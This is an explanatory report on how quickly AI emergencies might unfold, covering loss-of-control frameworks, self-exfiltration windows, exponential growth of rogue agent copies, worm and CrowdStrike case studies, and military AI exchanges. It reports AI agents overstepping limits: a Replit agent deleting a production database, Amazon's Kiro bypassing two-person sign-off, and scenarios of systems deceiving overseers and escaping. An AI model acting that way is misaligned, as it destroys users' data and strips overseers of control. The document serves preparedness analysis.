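# How fast AI emergencies would unfold: minutes, days or months

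## The dispute over how fast an AI emergency would move

An AI emergency is an event that calls for urgent action because an AI system or its use causes or threatens severe harm. Governments have started to plan for such events. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines with China (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

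Experts disagree about how much time the people on such a hotline would have. Some officials and researchers think a crisis could escalate within minutes, before anyone in a capital understands what is happening. Others expect most dangerous AI events to build over days, weeks or months, because someone has to prepare them and many of the steps depend on laboratory work and committee decisions, which take time. Both views draw on real features of the technology, but the best-known statements of each are judgements based on few measured times.

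### What counts as an AI emergency

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* defines an AI catastrophe as one on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. An emergency requires only a serious threat, not damage on that scale. Emergencies differ from other kinds of AI harm in their urgency. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, write of "time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI". A hiring program that discriminates for years does real damage but doesn't require an immediate response.

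A trained AI model consists of a very large file of learned numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other file and run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking many steps on its own, using software tools such as a web browser or a command line.

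In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, and they find it difficult or impossible to regain control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in Gruetzemacher, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*).

The events that could turn into emergencies have little in common beyond the technology:

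- automated military or cyber exchanges, in which one country's systems react to another's before people on either side understand what happened
- intrusion campaigns, in which attackers use AI to break into computer networks
- agents that escape their test environments and enter outside systems
- theft of a model's weights from its developer
- rogue agent populations, which are copies of an agent that run outside anyone's control and obtain their own computing power
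- biological attacks by people who had help from an AI model
- capability jumps, in which AI systems gain an ability earlier than informed observers expected, or gain more of it

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, instead divide AI crises into four classes. One of these, the concentration of power, fits the idea of an emergency less well than the others. In one of their scenarios for that class, no government capability was indispensable, and they concede that the problem may not be one of acute response at all.

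A cyber exchange starts with a signal on a network, while a biological attack starts with a person working in a laboratory, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to unfold at the same speed.

### The case for minutes

The argument that an AI emergency would move fast starts from how software works. A program can act, observe the result and repeat this many times while a person is still reading the first alert. Programs can also be copied. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human expertise takes years to build and can't be copied directly, whereas an AI system can be replicated for the price of the computing power. And because networks cross borders, an event that starts in one country may affect another before anyone in the first has found the right official to call.

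*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes a scenario in which China learns that an advanced AI system in a third country has begun to behave strangely. The system is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls the United States on the hotline, and the two countries "may have only minutes to work together to avert ...".

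Ruhl does not explain why the two governments have only minutes. The scenario has also been under way for some time when the call takes place, because the odd behaviour began "recently" and amassing resources on stock markets takes a while even for a fast trader. The minutes cover only the last stage, so the governments would have had longer if someone had noticed the earlier stages.

A military version of the claim appeared in September 2026, in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. In that report, the minutes are how long Washington or Beijing might have to decide whether the other government had attacked. Leaders could have that little time even if the AI system had already stopped acting.

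Gruetzemacher describes a third mechanism, the "cascade event", in which a feedback loop or spreading failure among several AI systems moves too fast for humans to oversee, even though no system intends harm. The model is the financial flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another's sales and prices collapse. This is the strongest argument that an emergency could unfold in minutes, because it requires no exotic abilities, only fast systems that respond to each other.

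Much of the older talk of minutes is about "takeoff", AI's possible rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, rather than about emergencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff in 2014 as one that occurs over "some short temporal interval, such as minutes, hours, or days". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2008 of "a timescale of weeks or less". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, repeats a description in which the jump could take "months—even minutes", a range too wide to be much use as an estimate.

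Another problem with takeoff speed is that it measures how fast an AI system improves, not how fast an emergency would unfold. A system could improve slowly for years and then be involved in a ten-minute crisis, or improve overnight and then need months to cause serious harm.

An AI attack could move faster than people and still be stopped. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, AI could speed up countermeasures as much as threats, so that neither side pulls ahead. This would depend on defenders having the systems in place and the authority to let them act.

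### The case for days, weeks or months

People who expect slower emergencies can agree that software acts quickly. They say the quick part is a small share of an emergency, because preparation and gaining access come first, and physical steps, limited computing power and the need for human approval add further delays.

In the loss-of-control scenario of Wasil and colleagues, much happens before control is lost. One generation of AI systems speeds up a company's research two- to threefold, and the next speeds it up tenfold, by preliminary estimates. Evaluations show that the newer system is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and the safety teams fear that it may soon hack its way out of the company's secure research space. Under pressure from competitors, the company still hands the system much of its research. The scenario is fiction written to test the government's readiness,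 and it gives no dates for these steps. But a sequence spanning two generations of models would take longer than an afternoon, and at several points somebody inside the company already knows enough to raise the alarm.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) makes the most explicit argument that physical steps determine how fast an AI emergency would unfold. If an AI system needs new knowledge, such as a working biological or manufacturing technique, before it can do great harm, it has to test ideas. In Luuk's model, a more intelligent system picks better ideas to test but cannot shorten the tests.

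The mathematics is simple enough to follow. Let r be the share of available ideas that would work. An agent of intelligence β, a number between 0 and 1, picks the best working idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of choosing a working idea is then

β + (1 − β)r.

If one idea in ten works, a strong agent with β = 0.9 chooses well 91% of the time and a weak one with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the strong agent advances a little under five times as fast. As working ideas become rarer, its advantage grows towards 0.9/0.1, or nine times, but never exceeds it.

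Luuk then ran simulations in which a physical test took a hundred times as long as a digital one. An agent with perfect judgement (β = 1) finished in 9.4 units of time in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. Requiring slow authorization for ten steps in the digital setting cut the strong agent's advantage over the weak one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because a stronger agent has to wait just as long for approval.

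The gap between 9.4 and 902 comes mostly from the hundredfold difference that Luuk built into the simulation. The simulation shows what follows if tests are slow and intelligence cannot speed them up, but whether those conditions hold in a given field is an empirical question. A system that could replace some experiments with good computer models would be less limited by slow tests.

Luuk says the argument does not cover purely digital harm, where tests are quick, or a "disaster waiting to happen", in which the means of catastrophe already exist and an intruder only has to get past a narrow barrier of authorization. These limits are probably the most useful part of the paper for the dispute about speed, because they identify a crux that both sides could accept, namely whether the harm requires anything new to be learned or built in the physical world.

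The words "fast" and "slow" also cause confusion in this dispute. Luuk counts anything from minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and months to years as slow. A twelve-day crisis is fast by that standard, but a diplomat might be glad to have that much time.

Hardware is the other physical limit on speed. An agent can copy its weights in a moment, but each running copy occupies chips that someone owns and pays for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that some changes in AI can be made quickly in software, while others are slowed by hardware or the need for experiments. It says responses vary in the same way, since some safeguards need only a quick update and others require testing, standards and coordination between institutions.

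The title of an opinion article by Yang (2026), *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, contrasts two analogies that imply different speeds. A missile in flight leaves its target minutes to respond, while an outbreak usually leaves a health service weeks.

### What the works on slow AI risk say about speed

People often cite three well-known works in support of the slow side of this dispute. None of them is about how long an emergency would last, and it is easy to overstate how much they support that side.

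Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect transformative economic and societal effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades", because societies adopt new technologies slowly and unevenly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that a long causal chain runs from a gain in capability to an effect on society, giving institutions many points at which to intervene.

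This forecast is about whole economies, so it doesn't rule out a ten-minute emergency on a power grid. Electricity likewise took decades to spread but could still kill a person in a second. The chain may also be shorter when the developer is the first user, as in the scenario of Wasil and colleagues, where the company uses the dangerous system for its own research. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI a technology like the others.

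*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that there is a different danger, that AI could replace people in the economy, culture and government until humans have no real influence over the systems they live in. This would not require a sudden jump in capability or a coordinated grab for power. The paper's six core claims don't specify how long the process would take. The closest they come is a remark about history, that societal systems "can change radically in a matter of years". Gruetzemacher, who calls a similar process "slow capture", also says it would take years.

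Such a process doesn't fit the idea of an emergency well. There may be no day when anyone has reason to use a hotline, even though the harm could be as great as in any sudden event, and possibly permanent.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws the most often cited distinction, between decisive and accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects beyond recovery. Accumulative risk consists of many smaller disruptions that wear down a society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The erosion takes years, but once triggered, the collapse may be very quick as failures spread from one weakened system to the next, and somebody who detected only the trigger would experience a sudden crisis.

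*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, treats their scenarios as one gradual family. That may be fair for questions of cause, but the scenarios differ in speed because only Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires a trigger.

### Why the answer matters

Suppose that two governments need a week to exchange technical evidence about an incident and agree on a joint step. In a two-month crisis they could do this up to eight times, so if they found that their first step had failed, they could try another. In a ten-minute crisis they would have only what they had arranged beforehand, such as an automatic cut-off, standing orders or perhaps a telephone line. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes a line of this kind, which US officials announced before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026. Because a fast crisis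 leaves no time to negotiate from scratch, the think tank Chatham House recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements in calm times.

Some early evidence suggests that governments would be short of time even in the slower cases. Mengesha and colleagues assessed whether a government could use a given capability within the timescale of a given scenario. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that it could not unless it had prepared. Biological and cyber scenarios came out somewhat better because existing institutions could take on part of the work. These results are tentative, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

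To prepare for the worst case, an emergency that unfolds within minutes, a government must hand decisions to automatic systems or to junior staff with standing authority, and both will sometimes respond to false alarms. This is tolerable when a false alarm means losing an hour of trading, and stock exchanges accept it. Gruetzemacher favours automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, but considers them generally unsuitable for triggering a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure because the consequences of a mistake would be so severe.

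The opposite error is to rely on consultation when the event will be over before the first meeting. Metreweli's warning about open-weight models concerns this kind of event: "Released models cannot be recalled," she said. According to Lin, Alibaba said in August 2026 that its Qwen models had recorded more than 3 billion downloads in six months. If a dangerous ability were discovered in a model that had spread that widely, the harm might still be months away, but the developer would have been unable to withdraw the model since the day of its release.

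## Onset, escalation and irreversibility as separate speeds

A dangerous open-weight model could become impossible to recall long before it does any harm. Two officials could disagree about how fast the resulting emergency is and both be right, because one could be timing how soon the model became impossible to recall and the other how soon it caused harm.

### The timeline

An emergency begins with its onset, the first event in the chain that leads to harm, whether or not anyone notices it. Detection comes when somebody who can respond, or who can alert those who can, realizes that something is wrong. Escalation is the period after onset when the harm, or the conflict it causes, grows. Irreversibility is the point after which people can no longer undo the harm or its cause with the means they have. The response window is the time between detection and irreversibility, when anyone who wants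 to change the outcome has to decide what to do and then do it.

An emergency can be slow in one of these respects and fast in another. In Ruhl's hotline scenario, the emergency builds slowly but is detected late, which leaves little time to respond. In a flash crash, prices collapse within minutes, but much of the harm is reversible because the exchange can cancel trades afterwards.

Sometimes people learn of an action only after it has taken effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 types of failure, one of which is "no timely intervention". In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a company founder's production database, and the founder found out only after the deletion was complete. Without a backup, such a deletion is irreversible before anyone detects it, which leaves no time to respond. In another incident,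 Amazon's agent Kiro bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and abruptly took a cloud service in mainland China offline, but the outage ended after roughly thirteen hours. Incidents like these are much too small to count as emergencies, though a larger event could also take effect before anyone noticed it.

The time available to act also depends on who is responding. A company may detect an incident days before it tells its own government, which may then hesitate before telling another government. Because the harm becomes irreversible at the same moment for all of them, whoever learns of the incident last has the least time to act.

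### How long growth takes

Many of the emergencies that people worry about involve something that multiplies, such as infected computers or copies of an agent. If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, the time it takes to grow from N₀ to N is

time to grow = doubling time × log₂(N/N₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Growth from 1 unit to 8 takes three doublings (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8), and growth from 1 to 100,000 takes about 16.6. With a doubling time of ten seconds, growth to 100,000 takes less than three minutes. With a doubling time of an hour, it takes about 17 hours, and with a doubling time of a month, about 17 months.

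Suppose, purely for illustration, that an emergency becomes irreversible at 100,000 units. The time that remains then depends on how many units there are when somebody detects it:

| Doubling time | Time left at 1 unit | Time left at 1,000 units | Time left at 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 min 46 s | 66 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 1 hour | 16.6 hours | 6.6 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1 month | 16.6 months | 6.6 months | 3.3 months |

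How long the emergency takes to become irreversible depends far more on the doubling time than on the final number of units. Raising the threshold for irreversibility tenfold, to a million units, would add only 3.3 doublings. Shortening the doubling time from a month to an hour would make the whole process more than 700 times as fast.

Steady doubling is also easy to overlook at the start. When the count reaches 1,000 units, which is only 1% of the final number, 60% of the time has already passed. Someone who notices the problem at 50,000 units has one doubling left.

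### Why growth slows, or never starts

Nothing can keep doubling forever. Malicious software that picks its targets at random slows down because it increasingly hits computers it has already infected, just as an epidemic slows when fewer people can still catch the disease. Copies of an AI agent need chips, which are in limited supply.

The simplest model of this is logistic growth, which multiplies the growth rate per unit by (1 − N/K), where K is the largest number that the environment can support. While N is small, this factor is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. When N reaches half of K, each unit multiplies at half its original rate, and as N approaches K the growth almost stops. The time to grow becomes

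time to grow = initial doubling time × log₂[N(K − N₀) / (N₀(K − N))].

If the limit K is 100,000 and the initial doubling time is an hour, growth from 1 unit to 50,000 takes about 16.6 hours, only an hour longer than it would without a limit. Growth to 90,000 takes almost 20 hours, and growth to 99,000 takes about 23.

The slowdown therefore comes too late to help much if the danger point lies well below K. A limit protects people mainly when it is lower than the danger point. If the harm becomes irreversible at 100,000 infected machines but only 30,000 have the flaw that the software exploits, the emergency can't get that far, however short the doubling time, unless the attackers find another flaw, which would take them some time.

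Incidents may also fail to multiply. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models AI incidents that trigger further incidents. Such a chain grows if each incident triggers more than one other on average, and dies out if each triggers fewer than one. The paper calls it an open empirical question whether incidents amplify or weaken as they pass between agents, and cites one study, by Jamshidi and colleagues, that found weakening. Predictions of a runaway cascade among AI agents assume that incidents amplify.

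### Whether a response arrives in time

A response can work only if

time to decide + time to act < response window.

In the example with a doubling time of an hour, a team that detects the growth at 1,000 units has 6.6 hours left. If it needs three hours to decide and two to act, it finishes with about an hour and a half to spare, although by then it has to deal with 32,000 units. If the same team detects the growth at 10,000 units, it has only 3.3 hours and fails. Finishing in time doesn't guarantee success, since the action also has to work.

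Few published cases give these times separately. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quotes one that OpenAI disclosed. The company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not kill the run until two and a half hours after that. If the agent had been doing something that doubled every ten minutes, it would have doubled 15 times during those two and a half hours, growing about 33,000-fold.

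The same seems to be true in ordinary cybersecurity. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) found that even the slowest language model tested took less than two minutes to analyse a five-minute window of network activity. The paper adds that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the time in a coordinated response. A faster detector would make little difference to an organization that needs several hours to approve a shutdown.

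Responding can also take longer as the emergency grows. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can review about 50 a week. Clearing the backlog at that rate would take 100 weeks, and the agents would keep working and setting off more flags in the meantime. The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic's description of its routine reviews, so it's a poor guide to what a company could do in a crisis, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could probably speed up. I expect the backlog would still delay the response, but by much less than their calculation implies.

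Responders can save time by deciding what to do before the onset. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that an accountable person define an "action envelope", a set of actions that a machine may take without asking anyone, such as cutting off a computer that is leaking data. The organization must be able to reverse each action quickly enough to tolerate a mistake. This reduces the time to decide almost to zero, but only for measures that are easy to undo. It would not help a government whose only effective option was to shut down part of its power grid.

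The response condition differs from what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls control lag, in which AI systems change faster than people can assess the changes and adapt their safeguards. Control lag arises in the ordinary course of development, and a developer can remove it by postponing a release until the safeguards are ready, but nobody can postpone an emergency that has already begun.

### Irreversibility before harm, or never

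An AI emergency can become irreversible long before the worst of the damage, as it does when a model's weights leak.

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the day that matters for planning is the one on which people trying to reduce overall AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AI. If this is right, a government that waited for visible harm before responding would start too late to reduce the risk significantly.

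A single day is a simplification, though, because people usually lose influence over a process gradually. A late response may still help, though less than an early one. In such cases the response window has no sharp end, and the condition above becomes a rough guide.

In other emergencies, people never lose the ability to stop further harm. Engineers can restore power even after a blackout that has lasted for days, though they can't bring back anyone who died because of it. An emergency can therefore cause irreversible harm from its first minute while its cause remains entirely fixable. When deciding how to respond, it is usually more useful to ask whether people can still stop further harm than whether some harm is already permanent.

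Whether harm can be reversed depends partly on preparation. An organization with a good backup can recover from a deletion that would ruin one without. For loss of control, Gruetzemacher proposes measures that would turn some cases in which regaining control is "impossible" into cases in which it is merely "extremely costly". One is to build autonomous robots that stop working unless they receive regular cryptographic authorization from infrastructure under human control. This would give people more time to respond.

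It's often hard to tell whether an emergency has become irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failure to recover within a finite period does not prove that a loss is permanent. Investigators can often work out the time of onset from records. The end of the response window is more often an estimate, and the people who most need it have to make it during the emergency.

### Three frameworks for degrees of lost control

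Three recent frameworks for ordering loss-of-control events include some discussion of timing, though none is mainly about speed.

The earliest of these sources is Apollo Research's playbook on loss of control, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, from November 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They rated the scenarios on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall rather than standing the fallen ones up again.

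From this they derived three degrees:

- deviation, which causes limited harm and is easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion, a threshold that they adapted from a US government risk assessment
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and affects humanity as a whole, as extinction would

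Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the bounded category and four into the strict one. Pistillo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the playbook, describe the AI agent incidents of 2026 as the first real cases of bounded loss of control.

Persistence is the closest thing to a measure of time in the playbook, since Stix and colleagues reason that harm that is harder to interrupt will usually last longer. But they had no separate data for persistence and scored it with the same cost estimate they used for severity. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both scales, so we can't tell from their graph whether a very short event could be devastating or a minor one could last for years. They list such cases as a subject for future research.

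Their remarks on timing are more useful than the graph. They call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when people lost control, especially before any damage is visible. They also describe a "suspended" loss of control, in which a harmful outcome is on its way but has not arrived. For example, an AI system might be accumulating resources while the people around it don't know that anything is wrong. This state comes after onset and before the harm, and often before detection. They say only that the outcome's arrival "could be quick or devolve over time".

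*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out a warning scale with five levels above a baseline of zero. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published it in February 2026. At Level 1, researchers see warning signs such as deception or resistance to shutdown only in tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems that people use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, evidence of concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed and there is large-scale harm.

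Above one threshold on the scale, people can no longer restore the systems to a safe state without "destructive measures". In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about the report, Verma says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The same interview uses Hemingway's line "Gradually, and then suddenly" to describe how control might be lost.

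Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to begin slowly, as AI systems gain influence in one area after another, and then escalate quickly. They warn that these systems act faster than people can respond, so at the highest levels there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain them.

The scale has two weaknesses as a guide to timing. Its lower levels describe how far warning signs have spread across the industry, so a single fast incident could go from a laboratory straight to Level 5. Measurable harm also first appears at Level 4, the same level at which reversal becomes doubtful, so the scale has no obvious place for a case that is irreversible long before it does any harm, such as a leak of a dangerous model's weights.

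Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 builds on the playbook but sorts response measures into classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 measures affect no more than a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or cutting network connections. Class 2 measures are emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as power, which could affect billions of people. As a rule, the authorities should use a class of measures only if the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause.

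Gruetzemacher explicitly uses speed to sort only accidental cases, along with how tightly linked the AI systems are and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. Adversarial cases, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, are sorted by the system's capability, though one of them is defined by time. In the "self-exfiltration window", a highly capable system has just escaped but has not yet set up copies elsewhere, so the authorities can still cut off the computers it depends on. Stopping it becomes much harder once it has spread.

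Gruetzemacher also separates containment, which stops an incident from getting worse, from neutralization, which removes the threat. If the authorities lift containment too early, they may face almost the same danger as before. Containment can therefore give them time, but it does more harm the longer it lasts, since even a few days without digital infrastructure could severely disrupt supply chains.

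A Class 2 shutdown, the most drastic response, requires very high confidence that the threat is real and approval at the highest political level. Gruetzemacher concedes that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. The response meant for emergencies in which delay could be most dangerous would therefore tend to take the longest to decide on.

All three frameworks give more weight to whether people can stop the harm or regain control than to how fast events unfold. They allow for both gradual and sudden cases, and they recommend that governments and companies agree on plans before an incident. They differ on how to treat the most extreme outcomes. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their analysis because they considered it too uncertain, whereas Gruetzemacher counts permanent loss of control as "impossible" to recover from even if humanity survives.

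None of the three gives measured durations for the stages of an emergency. The closest is Gruetzemacher's estimate that "slow capture" would take years, while the self-exfiltration window is described only as narrow. The framework also leaves out detection and verification, although Gruetzemacher says both are closely tied to the speed of an incident. Without a time of detection, no one can work out how long a response window would be.

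## Emergencies that could run their course in minutes

The claim that an AI emergency could be over in minutes is hard to test without measured times. Such times exist for computer failures that involved no AI, and some of those failures reached almost their full size within ten minutes. For the other possible mechanism, an exchange of attacks between two countries' automated systems, there are only scenarios and war games. The measured failures still help in judging these scenarios because they show what must already be in place for an emergency to unfold that fast.

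### A worm and a faulty update

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began to spread slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The researchers' first announcement, sent to a mailing list for network operators (NANOG, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, 2003), reported at least 75,000 infected computers and a peak rate of over 55 million internet addresses probed per second, about three minutes after release.

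Slammer spread so fast because it did not have to wait for replies. The whole program fitted into one small packet of data, which each infected machine sent to random addresses as quickly as its connection allowed. Code Red, a 2001 worm that did have to wait for replies, took about 37 minutes to double the number of machines it had infected.

If the Slammer worm had kept its early pace until it ran short of targets, it would have infected 90% of 75,000 machines in 2 minutes and 45 seconds, according to the logistic formula. It took longer because it clogged the networks it spread through. An AI system could hardly have made it much faster, since the capacity of the cables and routers limited its speed.

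Nobody could have organized a response in that time. Installing Microsoft's fix for the flaw beforehand would have worked, and it had been available for six months. But the damage was mostly reversible. Slammer overloaded networks and disabled database servers, but it carried no destructive code. Restarting a computer removed it, and network operators had it under control within hours by blocking the traffic it used. A worm that spread as fast and also wiped data would be much worse. NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine that spread far beyond it, destroyed data and caused billions of dollars in losses worldwide.

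The second measured case was a faulty file that did not copy itself. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent the configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file caused Falcon to read memory out of bounds, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows.

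CrowdStrike's 78-minute response was quick for a company, about half the time OpenAI took to stop the run its monitoring had flagged. But it came too late for the computers that had already loaded the file. Many of them crashed each time they started, so they could not download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a recovery mode, often in person, and delete the file by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, 97% of its Windows installations were back online after six days and about 99% after ten. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days.

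### What has to be in place already

Both events depended on the ability to act on computers without asking their owners first. CrowdStrike's customers had allowed the company to send out files of this kind at any time, and even those who had chosen to delay new versions of the software received the file. Slammer used the flaw to run its own code on servers without permission.

The computers also had to be connected at the time and share a weakness. Machines that were off throughout the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was distributing its faulty file were unaffected. Slammer could infect only computers with Microsoft's database software, and the CrowdStrike file did not affect Apple or Linux machines.

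Researchers have built worms guided by AI models in laboratories. Such worms might be able to spread without a shared weakness by looking for a different flaw on each machine. They would probably spread more slowly, since a worm that has to study every target is unlikely to double its infections every 8.5 seconds. AI could also make fast failures more common, for example by finding widespread flaws before the manufacturer does, though this would have less effect on how long each emergency lasts.

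### An exchange between two countries' systems

In September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, two security experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals for keeping accidents with military AI from turning into a conflict. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses of AI in national security. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Sisson and Jiang's fears and proposals.

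Jiang warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might take the response for an attack and retaliate before it understands what happened.

Such an exchange could start only if the first response crossed a border. If a defensive system only blocked traffic or isolated its own machines, a rival could not easily mistake that for an attack. The system would have to reach into a computer in the other country, for instance to disable the server from which the suspicious activity seemed to come. That server might belong to a hospital, and the activity might be the work of criminals who had broken into it. The second country would then detect a real intrusion by a foreign military, and if its own system followed a similar rule, that system would strike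 back within seconds.

An exchange of cyberattacks between two governments' automated defences could run its course in minutes only if both governments had authorized their systems to act abroad without human approval. Each system would also need a way into the other's networks, and finding a route into a well-defended network usually takes far longer than the exchange would last. The systems' shared weakness would be a tendency to mistake countermeasures for attacks. There is little public evidence on whether either government has set up its defences this way, and no recorded case of such an exchange between states.

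Sisson proposes that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or on its strategically important infrastructure, because an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control. The country under attack might then be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

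Jiang proposes explicit bans on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also proposes protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks, and a hotline for military AI incidents. The two countries would need to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, Jiang argues, since otherwise each could use the phrase for a different degree of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

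Human approval would slow an exchange even if only one side required it. Suppose each side makes five moves and a machine needs two seconds for each move, so the exchange takes 20 seconds. If one side has to wait 15 minutes for an officer's approval before each of its moves, the same exchange takes an hour and a quarter, long enough for someone to call the other capital. But the side that waits will sometimes act too late to protect itself, which is why armed forces are tempted to automate.

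Writers on military AI often call a runaway exchange a "flash war", after the 2010 stock market flash crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* points out that nobody can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. It suggests that arms treaties could require an automatic pause in offensive operations when fighting escalates too rapidly, as measured by things like the number of combatants and the spread of the front. Those quantities normally change over hours or days, so a pause that depended on them would probably come too late for the exchange Jiang describes.

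### Minutes to decide and days of crisis

Experts cited by Reuters say leaders might have only minutes to respond if an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation. Reuters does not explain this estimate, but it most likely comes from missile flight times. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), nuclear command systems have traditionally given leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, come much closer before anyone detects them and can reduce this time to less than ten minutes.

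Unlike a missile in flight, interference with a command network would give leaders a deadline of minutes only if they feared it was the start of a strike that would destroy their ability to retaliate. A government whose missile submarines would survive such a strike has time to find out what is causing the interference. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related argument that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could strike back after an attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that make rapid escalation more likely. The claim that leaders would have only minutes is therefore most plausible for a country with a small or exposed arsenal, or when a false missile warning arrives at the same time as the interference.

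AI could also shorten warning time more directly. In Keating (2026), *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the nonproliferation scholar Stephen Herzog imagines that the United States tries to launch a conventionally armed long-range missile at a Chinese target, but the launch fails. An AI system managing the battle then reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This would be efficient, but it could leave China seconds instead of minutes to judge whether it was under nuclear attack.

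A crisis can last days or months even if parts of it run their course in minutes. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones could find and destroy them. One military analysis called this cycle a "90-second war", according to AI Frontiers, but the cycle repeated for months. India and Pakistan both used AI-augmented weapons in May 2025. Their conflict escalated quickly to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). It lasted for days.

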